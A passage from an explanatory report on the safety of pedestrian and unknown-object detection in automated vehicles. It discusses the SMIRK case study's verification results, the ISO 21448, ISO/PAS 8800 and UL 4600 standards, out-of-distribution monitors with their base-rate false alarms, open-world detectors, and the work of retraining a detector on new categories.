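The operational design domain is deliberately easy. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road with clear markings, in clear daylight and without other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulator's catalogue supplied eight figures: six adults in various clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. It also supplied five shapes, such as cones and cubes, for which the car should not brake.

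The researchers ran 616 scenarios with each figure, varying its speed, direction and starting position. Three adults appeared only in the development data and two others only in the internal tests. The sixth adult, the boy and the construction worker were kept for the final verification, which engineers from another company carried out. This is a stricter separation than a random division of the images. The table shows the verification results with and without the check for unfamiliar images:

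| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone made too many false detections. The check removed most of them, including every false detection of a cube or pyramid, but it also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

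Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but their own figures cast doubt on this. One requirement, as written, allows at most 1 percent of five-frame sequences to contain two or more misses, but they judge the results against a limit of 3 percent. The complete system's rate was 2.3 percent, which is within the limit they used but too high for the written requirement.

The other doubt concerns the construction worker. He accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 misses that the check added, all of them within 50 metres. The three figures in the verification data followed the same routes, so he should appear in about a third of the images at that distance, or roughly 31,000. On this estimate, SMIRK missed him in about 8 percent of them. The limit of 7 percent applies to all pedestrians together, but another requirement is that the component must identify pedestrians whatever their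 appearance. Because the detector performed worst on the boy at long range, the researchers examined his results separately and found that they met the limits, but they did not do this for the worker.

The check was trained on three adults in ordinary or business clothes, so it may have rejected the worker because of his work clothes. In operation, once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps treating that object as an anomaly, so a mistaken rejection in one frame can prevent it from braking for a person at all.

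The verification set has 208,884 images, but they come from fewer than 2,000 scenarios and show only three people. The set is therefore closer to three trials than to 200,000 as evidence of how SMIRK handles different kinds of clothing.

The researchers also tested the whole system. From 2,430 combinations of six variables, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's direction, they chose 25 so that every pair of values occurred at least once. SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and the car had hardly slowed when it hit them. In the other, the person was 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before impact. Neither collision breaks the requirement, which is about starting to brake. SMIRK did not brake in any of 13 scenarios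 with shapes, and it also passed when the researchers repeated all 38 scenarios with slightly different values.

The 25 pedestrian scenarios are better understood as a search for combinations of conditions that cause problems than as a random sample of real encounters. If they had been a random sample, they would put an upper bound of 11 percent on the probability that SMIRK fails to brake.

The whole case depends on the simulator. One data requirement is that the images include every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain, and SMIRK meets it because the researchers took the list of types from the simulator's catalogue. The catalogue has no wheelchair users, girls or female construction workers. The researchers also warn that a simulated scene contains only what somebody has put there, so the images included hardly any objects that the detector might mistake for a person. They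 consider it an open question how to specify such examples for simulated data, and say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

Publishing the case in such detail made it possible to find these weaknesses. An assessor told only that SMIRK had met all its requirements could not have found that most of the added misses involved one figure.

### What the standards require

Besides ISO 26262, which deals with faults in a car's electronics, three documents set out what carmakers should include in such an argument. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from the limits of a design and attributes these hazards to "functional insufficiencies". The current edition (ISO, 2022) distinguishes two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the description of what the system should do, and a performance insufficiency is a failure to do it well enough. A label guide that leaves out wheelchair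 users is an example of the first, and a detector that misses them even though the guide includes them is an example of the second.

Developers must look for insufficiencies of both kinds and for the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun or an unusual posture. They evaluate the system in known scenarios, then assess the remaining risk from unknown ones. Borg and colleagues describe this as a loop, in which a hazardous scenario found during validation is added to the known ones and may lead to a design change. The 2022 edition also added a chapter on monitoring the system after it goes on sale.

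Under the standard, developers set the acceptance criterion, the level of risk that counts as reasonable. One of the standard's examples is a limit of one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. Suppose a company chose a limit of one serious pedestrian crash per 100 million kilometres. To show with 95 percent confidence, by driving alone, that its system met this limit, the company would need 300 million kilometres without such a crash. It would have to start again after any important change to the software. Estimates of how likely the system is to meet a new kind of object do not avoid this problem, because they do not measure the harm that would result.

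ISO is working on a new edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* that will replace the 2022 text. It reached the working-draft stage, which is early in the process, on 3 July 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles and is meant for use with the other two ISO standards. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends deriving safety requirements from sources including the definition of the input space (the range of inputs the component is supposed to handle) and insufficiencies discovered in operation. Using the latter implies that developers will have to revise the specification. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 also covers the quality and coverage of training and test data, and monitoring while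 the car is driving.

A team defining the input space for a pedestrian detector can list weather, distances and types of clothing, as Borg and colleagues did, but it cannot list every image that shows a pedestrian. It can still check whether the data match the list and whether the list matches conditions on the roads where the car will drive.

UL 4600, an American standard, is built around the safety case. Its latest edition, the third, dates from March 2023. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the standard's scope as vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it suits a robotaxi better than an emergency brake that assists a driver. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that UL 4600 names problems with neural networks, such as their vulnerability to manipulated inputs, and requires a rigorous justification for every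 safety claim.

The same paper compares these and other standards, and concludes that together they do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks, because those limitations are so varied. It adds that ISO 21448 does not explicitly mention deep neural networks, though the standard's introduction does name machine learning among the techniques to which it is relevant. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for self-driving cars, and that UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 fill the gap. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete for language models in vehicles, which matters here only if a carmaker uses such a model to interpret camera images.

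Borg and colleagues point out a more basic limit, which is that standards such as ISO 21448 specify what a safety case must contain but leave each company to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. A company could follow the process carefully and still use a test set with only two night images, or labels that omit a tenth of the people. The assessor would have to catch these flaws, and to do so needs the results for each group of pedestrians and the label guide, as well as the overall miss rate.

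## What can a system do about an object that fits none of its categories?

Developers cannot include every kind of object in their tests, so a car will sometimes encounter one that fits none of its categories. The car may be able to detect that the object looks unfamiliar, label it "unknown", or register only that something is in the way. Each method can find objects that an ordinary detector misses or mislabels, but choosing how the car should react is still hard when the object has not been identified.

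### Scoring how unfamiliar an object looks

A runtime monitor checks the perception system's output during operation and triggers a response, such as slowing down, when the car should not rely on that output. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that the response to an object outside the model's categories must not depend on getting a better label later, because none of the model's labels fits the object.

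The simplest monitor uses the detector's confidence. This fails for the deer in the earlier softmax example, which got the same share for "pedestrian" as a real person. An energy score takes the size of the raw scores into account:

S = ln(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The person's raw scores of 2, 1 and −1 give 2.35, and the deer's scores of −3, −4 and −6 give −2.65. A monitor that raises an alarm when the result is below 0 would flag the deer.

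Other monitors compare the features inside a box with those of familiar objects. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, tested several kinds of score on a detector trained on BDD100K, a driving dataset. The table shows how many unlisted objects each score caught when its threshold allowed false alarms for 5 percent of listed objects. The ranges cover two sets of unlisted objects.

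| Score | Unlisted objects caught |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 19–21% |
| Energy | 40–44% |
| Distance to the nearest familiar examples | 57–61% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 76–86% |

One method measures how far an object's features are from the average for each known category, then ranks the result only among bounding boxes of similar size that are likewise cut off, or not, by the edge of the image. The ranking kept the false alarm rate below 6 percent in every group of boxes, whereas a single threshold on the same distance produced a rate of 37 percent in one group. This matters for pedestrians because someone close to the side of the car is often partly outside the image.

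The unlisted objects came from everyday photographs rather than road scenes, so a monitor might partly be detecting the difference in image style. Lee and colleagues checked this by scoring background patches, and found that the scores differed little between the two kinds of image for BDD100K. They also show an error that would be harder to fix, in which a zebra is mistaken for a horse because the two look alike.

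A more serious limitation is that these monitors score only the boxes that the detector draws. As *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) notes, they therefore miss any object that the detector misses. In the tests on real road obstacles described below, an ordinary detector drew boxes around only 25.5 percent of the obstacles in one dataset. A monitor that caught 76 to 86 percent of those boxed obstacles would catch about a fifth of all the obstacles.

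### One real alarm in 500

Suppose that 1 object in 10,000 is unlisted, and that a monitor catches 95 percent of the unlisted objects but raises a false alarm for 5 percent of the listed ones. This is better than any result in the table. Among a million objects:

- 100 are unlisted, and the monitor catches 95 of them
- 999,900 are listed, and the monitor raises a false alarm for 49,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about 1 in 500. A car that passes 1,000 objects an hour and stops at every alarm will stop about 50 times an hour, but will stop for a real alarm only about once in ten hours. Catching all 100 unlisted objects would hardly change the proportion. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.01 percent.

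Waiting for several alarms in a row would not help much, because false alarms cluster just as misses do. A person in an unusual coat looks unusual in every frame. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images, for example, rejected the same construction worker thousands of times.

The monitor could also ignore objects outside the car's path. If 1 object in 100 is in the path, the car has a false alarm every two hours instead of 50 an hour. The share of alarms that are real stays the same, unless unlisted objects are more common in the path than elsewhere.

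False alarms do less harm when the response is milder. A robotaxi could slow down a little and leave more room around the object, which would delay it by a few seconds if the object turned out to be an ordinary van. An emergency braking system has fewer options because it acts only when a crash is imminent. It could warn the driver, but drivers would soon ignore a warning that is wrong 499 times out of 500.

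Ferreira and colleagues question whether monitors should aim to detect unfamiliar inputs. A detector trained on summer data may correctly label a person in winter clothes and mislabel an ordinary object. They recommend judging monitors by how well they catch wrong outputs. By that standard, an alarm about an object from a known category is useful if the detector mislabeled it.

### Detectors that report "unknown"

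An open-world detector has an additional output for objects that belong to none of its categories. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, trained one by putting unusual objects into street photographs:

1. A language model listed 90 kinds of object that are unusual in a street, including animals and household items.
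2. An image generator painted them onto the road or in place of ordinary objects.
3. An open-vocabulary detector checked each result and drew a box around the new object. In 1,307 places, the generator had replaced a car with another car, and the program restored the original.
4. The researchers retrained an existing detector with one extra category for all the unusual objects.

They compared it with an ordinary detector trained on the same street scenes, counting any box around an obstacle as a detection, whatever category the box was given. The obstacles in the test images were real.

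| Dataset | Ordinary detector: found (false detections) | With the extra category: found (false detections) |
|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5% (144) | 85.2% (471) |
| LostAndFound | 28.7% (3,932) | 64.6% (2,565) |
| RoadAnomaly | 60.9% (6,772) | 57.3% (1,222) |

The method does not need the right object to be among the 90 kinds. Removing the 20 kinds that also occur in the test images lowered the detector's average precision by at most 1.5 points. But even on RoadObstacle, where it did best, half of the "unknown" reports were wrong, and those images were chosen because they contain obstacles. Obstacles are much rarer on an ordinary road, so a larger share of the reports would be wrong there.

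Some apparent false detections may be real objects that nobody labelled. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, relabelled an existing test set of everyday photographs and raised its count of unknown objects from 433 to 1,853.

*WayPOP* (Mohan, Luz and colleagues, 2026) adds about 670 different 3D models of objects outside the known categories to real Waymo recordings, so that each object stays in place as the car drives past. It scores methods from 0 to 100 by panoptic quality, which combines the share of objects found, the number of false reports and the accuracy of the outlines. The best method for unknown objects scored 34.6 on them and 45.1 on the known categories. A system also has to recognise an unknown object as the same one across frames and cameras. Even when given perfect outlines, the tracker scored only 61.6 out of 100 on this.

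*NEST* (2026) reports finding 42.5 percent of unknown objects in one test on everyday photographs, compared with 14.4 percent for an earlier method. In another test on such photographs, it found only 29.8 percent, compared with 28.7 percent for the earlier method. Part of the gain came from reporting more unknown objects per image. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2025) offer an explanation for the low figures in *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection*. These detectors learn what an object looks like mainly from the known categories, so they tend to find unknown objects that resemble known ones and miss those that resemble them least.

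### Filled space without a name

Occupancy methods divide the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and predict which of them are filled. In principle, the car can then avoid a filled cube without knowing what fills it. Most versions also predict a category for each cube, but they choose it from a closed list. *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows a piece of clothing that a model labelled "bicyclist", and explains that such models tend to assign unfamiliar objects to rare known categories.

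Detecting which filled cubes belong to unlisted objects is still difficult. An earlier paper from the same group, *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025), reports an AuROC of 65.5 percent, the probability that a cube from an unlisted object gets a higher anomaly score than one from a listed object. Guessing would give 50 percent. *ProOOD* improved on its baseline by 19 points on a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. A car that brakes for any filled cube doesn't need this step, provided its perception system reports the cube as filled.

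A set of occupied cubes also does not show where one object ends and the next begins. Panoptic occupancy gives each object an identity, so a program can follow it over time, but *PanoBench* (2026) says that a shortage of labelled data has limited progress on this method. Class-free detectors, such as the one in *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025), instead draw 3D boxes around objects without assigning a category.

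Company filings reveal few details of what cars on the road use, such as the detection of occupied space that made Cruise's robotaxi brake in San Francisco. Employees of the suppliers Aptiv and Bosch co-wrote the studies by Ilyas and colleagues and Mohan and colleagues, but such research does not show what the suppliers' products do.

### Describing what nobody listed

Models trained on images and text can recognise many things that no driving dataset labels. In *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) review camera systems for protecting people on the road. They say that ordinary detectors often mislabel strollers and similar devices or treat them as background, and they recommend text prompts as a way to find wheelchair users and other rare groups without retraining. Like any list of phrases, these prompts help only with groups the engineers have thought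 of.

A general prompt might also cover objects that nobody has named. Mohan and colleagues tested five phrase-based methods with prompts such as "obstacle", "debris" and "road hazard". Four had a panoptic quality of 1 or less for unknown objects. The fifth, ODISE, scored 30.9, but only 23.6 on a second set of objects. Mohan and colleagues suspect it did better on the first set because those objects have common names that it could match.

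Some models generate a description without a prompt. In *OpenAD*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) tested such models, along with phrase-based ones, on 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets. They had labelled 6,597 objects that the original datasets left out, such as open manhole covers, cement blocks and motorcycles under rain covers. On the nuScenes scenes, 3D detectors with a fixed list of categories found none of the objects from categories missing from their training data, and the best open-world method found 12.7 percent.

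The zero is partly due to the scoring, which required a detector to name the object as well as locate it. Reporting a cement block as a "barrier" could therefore count as a miss, although a car would brake for either. The open-world methods were also much worse at finding familiar objects, and they reported irrelevant things such as the sky. Combining the best one with a specialist detector left recall for unfamiliar objects nearly unchanged, at 12.1 percent, and raised recall for familiar objects slightly above what the specialist achieved alone.

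A large general-purpose model may do better, but it takes time to answer. At 50 km/h, a car covers 14 metres during a one-second reply, which is most of the 21 metres it needs to stop. Such a model could still help a robotaxi decide what to do once it has slowed down.

### Sensors that fail in different ways

A lidar can register a deer that the camera's detector misses, and a radar can measure an object's speed in the dark. If a camera misses 60 percent of unlisted obstacles, a separate lidar system misses 20 percent, and their errors are independent, the two together miss 12 percent. Their errors often aren't independent, though. A thin cable is hard for both to detect, and Xia and colleagues found that lidar alone could not detect cables and nails close to the road surface.

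In tests on nuScenes scenes, adding lidar to a camera-based method raised the share of unfamiliar objects found from 7.2 to 12.7 percent. The lidar mainly helped to place objects at the right distance. Both versions used the same image model to find and name them, so the comparison does not test redundancy.

The benefit also depends on how the car combines the sensors. If either of two systems can trigger braking, the car misses fewer obstacles but has more false alarms. Two independent systems that each raise false alarms for 5 percent of objects would together do so for nearly 10 percent. SMIRK instead brakes only if its radar and camera agree. This prevents many false alarms, but even if the radar detects a deer, the car will not brake unless the deer is classified as a pedestrian from the camera image.

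### A plastic bag and a child

Class-free detection avoids the problem of categories as long as a car only needs to know where not to drive. But a car also has to predict whether an object will move or give way, and how bad a collision would be. For example, braking hard is justified for a crouching child but not for a plastic bag that takes up a similar amount of space.

Ferreira and colleagues make the same point about emergency brakes. In their example, a car should stop for a pedestrian but slow down only slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser scanner cannot tell the two apart. They consider stopping for every sensed object too conservative.

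A car that treated every unidentified object as the most dangerous thing it could be would have to slow down for harmless objects too. In the 2.5 seconds the car takes to stop from 50 km/h, a deer running at 10 metres per second covers 25 metres. If the car cannot distinguish a deer from a bin, it would have to slow down for every bin within 25 metres of its path. Uber's software instead assumed that objects labelled "other" would stay where they were. Measuring speed helps once an object is moving, but a deer at the roadside may stand still until the car is close.

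It may be enough for the system to assign the object a coarse category. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels* describes a detector that tries to report "unknown animal", for which a car should wait, or "unknown debris", which it can drive around. The detector learns a tree of categories in which, for example, an excavator belongs under "land vehicle". In one test on everyday photographs, it found 20.9 percent of the unknown objects and put 29.9 percent of those in the right group, so it found and correctly grouped about 6 percent of all the unknown objects. With a larger set of categories and a shallow tree, it found 26.8 percent and grouped 79.5 percent of those correctly, or about 21 percent overall. In another test, the training data left out whole branches of the tree, and the detector put only 4 to 5 percent of the objects it found in the right group.

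Someone has to choose these groups and label examples of them, as with any other category. Choosing them is easier than listing every category, because a car may need only a few groups that differ in how they move and how much a collision would harm them. But a detector trained without examples of animals has no basis for reporting "unknown animal".

### Teaching the detector a new category

Once a car has recorded an unlisted object, the company can add it to the list:

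1. A monitor, or an event such as a driver braking hard when the system did not, marks a recording for review.
2. People decide whether the object needs a new category or belongs in an existing one.
3. Annotators label examples, including any in the old training images, where the object has so far counted as background.
4. Engineers retrain the detector, test it again and send the update to the cars.

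The monitor from the base-rate example is far more useful here than for braking. If people spent ten seconds on each of its 50,090 alarms, finding the 95 unlisted objects would take 139 hours, which a company can afford. An AI model could do some of the sorting. Xia and colleagues used one to find unusual scenes and name the objects in them, with people checking each stage. The names were right about 90 percent of the time, though open manholes and fallen wires were difficult for the models they tried. This process misses objects that trigger no alarm or other event, however often the cars pass them.

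Learning new categories can make a detector worse at the old ones. Researchers test this by teaching the detector in stages, for instance 20 categories at a time. In one such test in *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels*, average precision on the categories learned so far fell from 57.9 with 20 categories to 32.7 with 80. Forgetting may not explain the whole drop, because the later categories may be harder. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels* limits forgetting by training again on some old examples, while *REAL-OW* (2026) tries to limit it without reusing old examples.

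The single extra category that Ilyas and colleagues added also lowered average precision from 42.3 to 41.4 for pedestrians and from 35.8 to 32.3 for bicycles, which are rarer in the training data. A company that adds "deer" must therefore measure the miss rate for people again before it releases the update.

This all takes time. Waymo needed a month to update all its cars after two of them hit the same towed pickup.

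### Driving where fewer surprises occur

Until an update is ready, a company can keep its cars away from places where the object is likely to appear. It can also choose a narrower operational design domain from the start. A fenced motorway has few pedestrians, wheelchair users or deer, although a lorry can still lose part of its load there.

Suppose this reduces the share of unlisted objects from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The monitor from the earlier example would then miss an unlisted object once in every two million objects instead of once in every 200,000. False alarms would be as frequent as before, so only about 1 alarm in 5,000 would be real. Narrowing the domain therefore makes the car safer, but it also makes each alarm an even weaker reason to stop.
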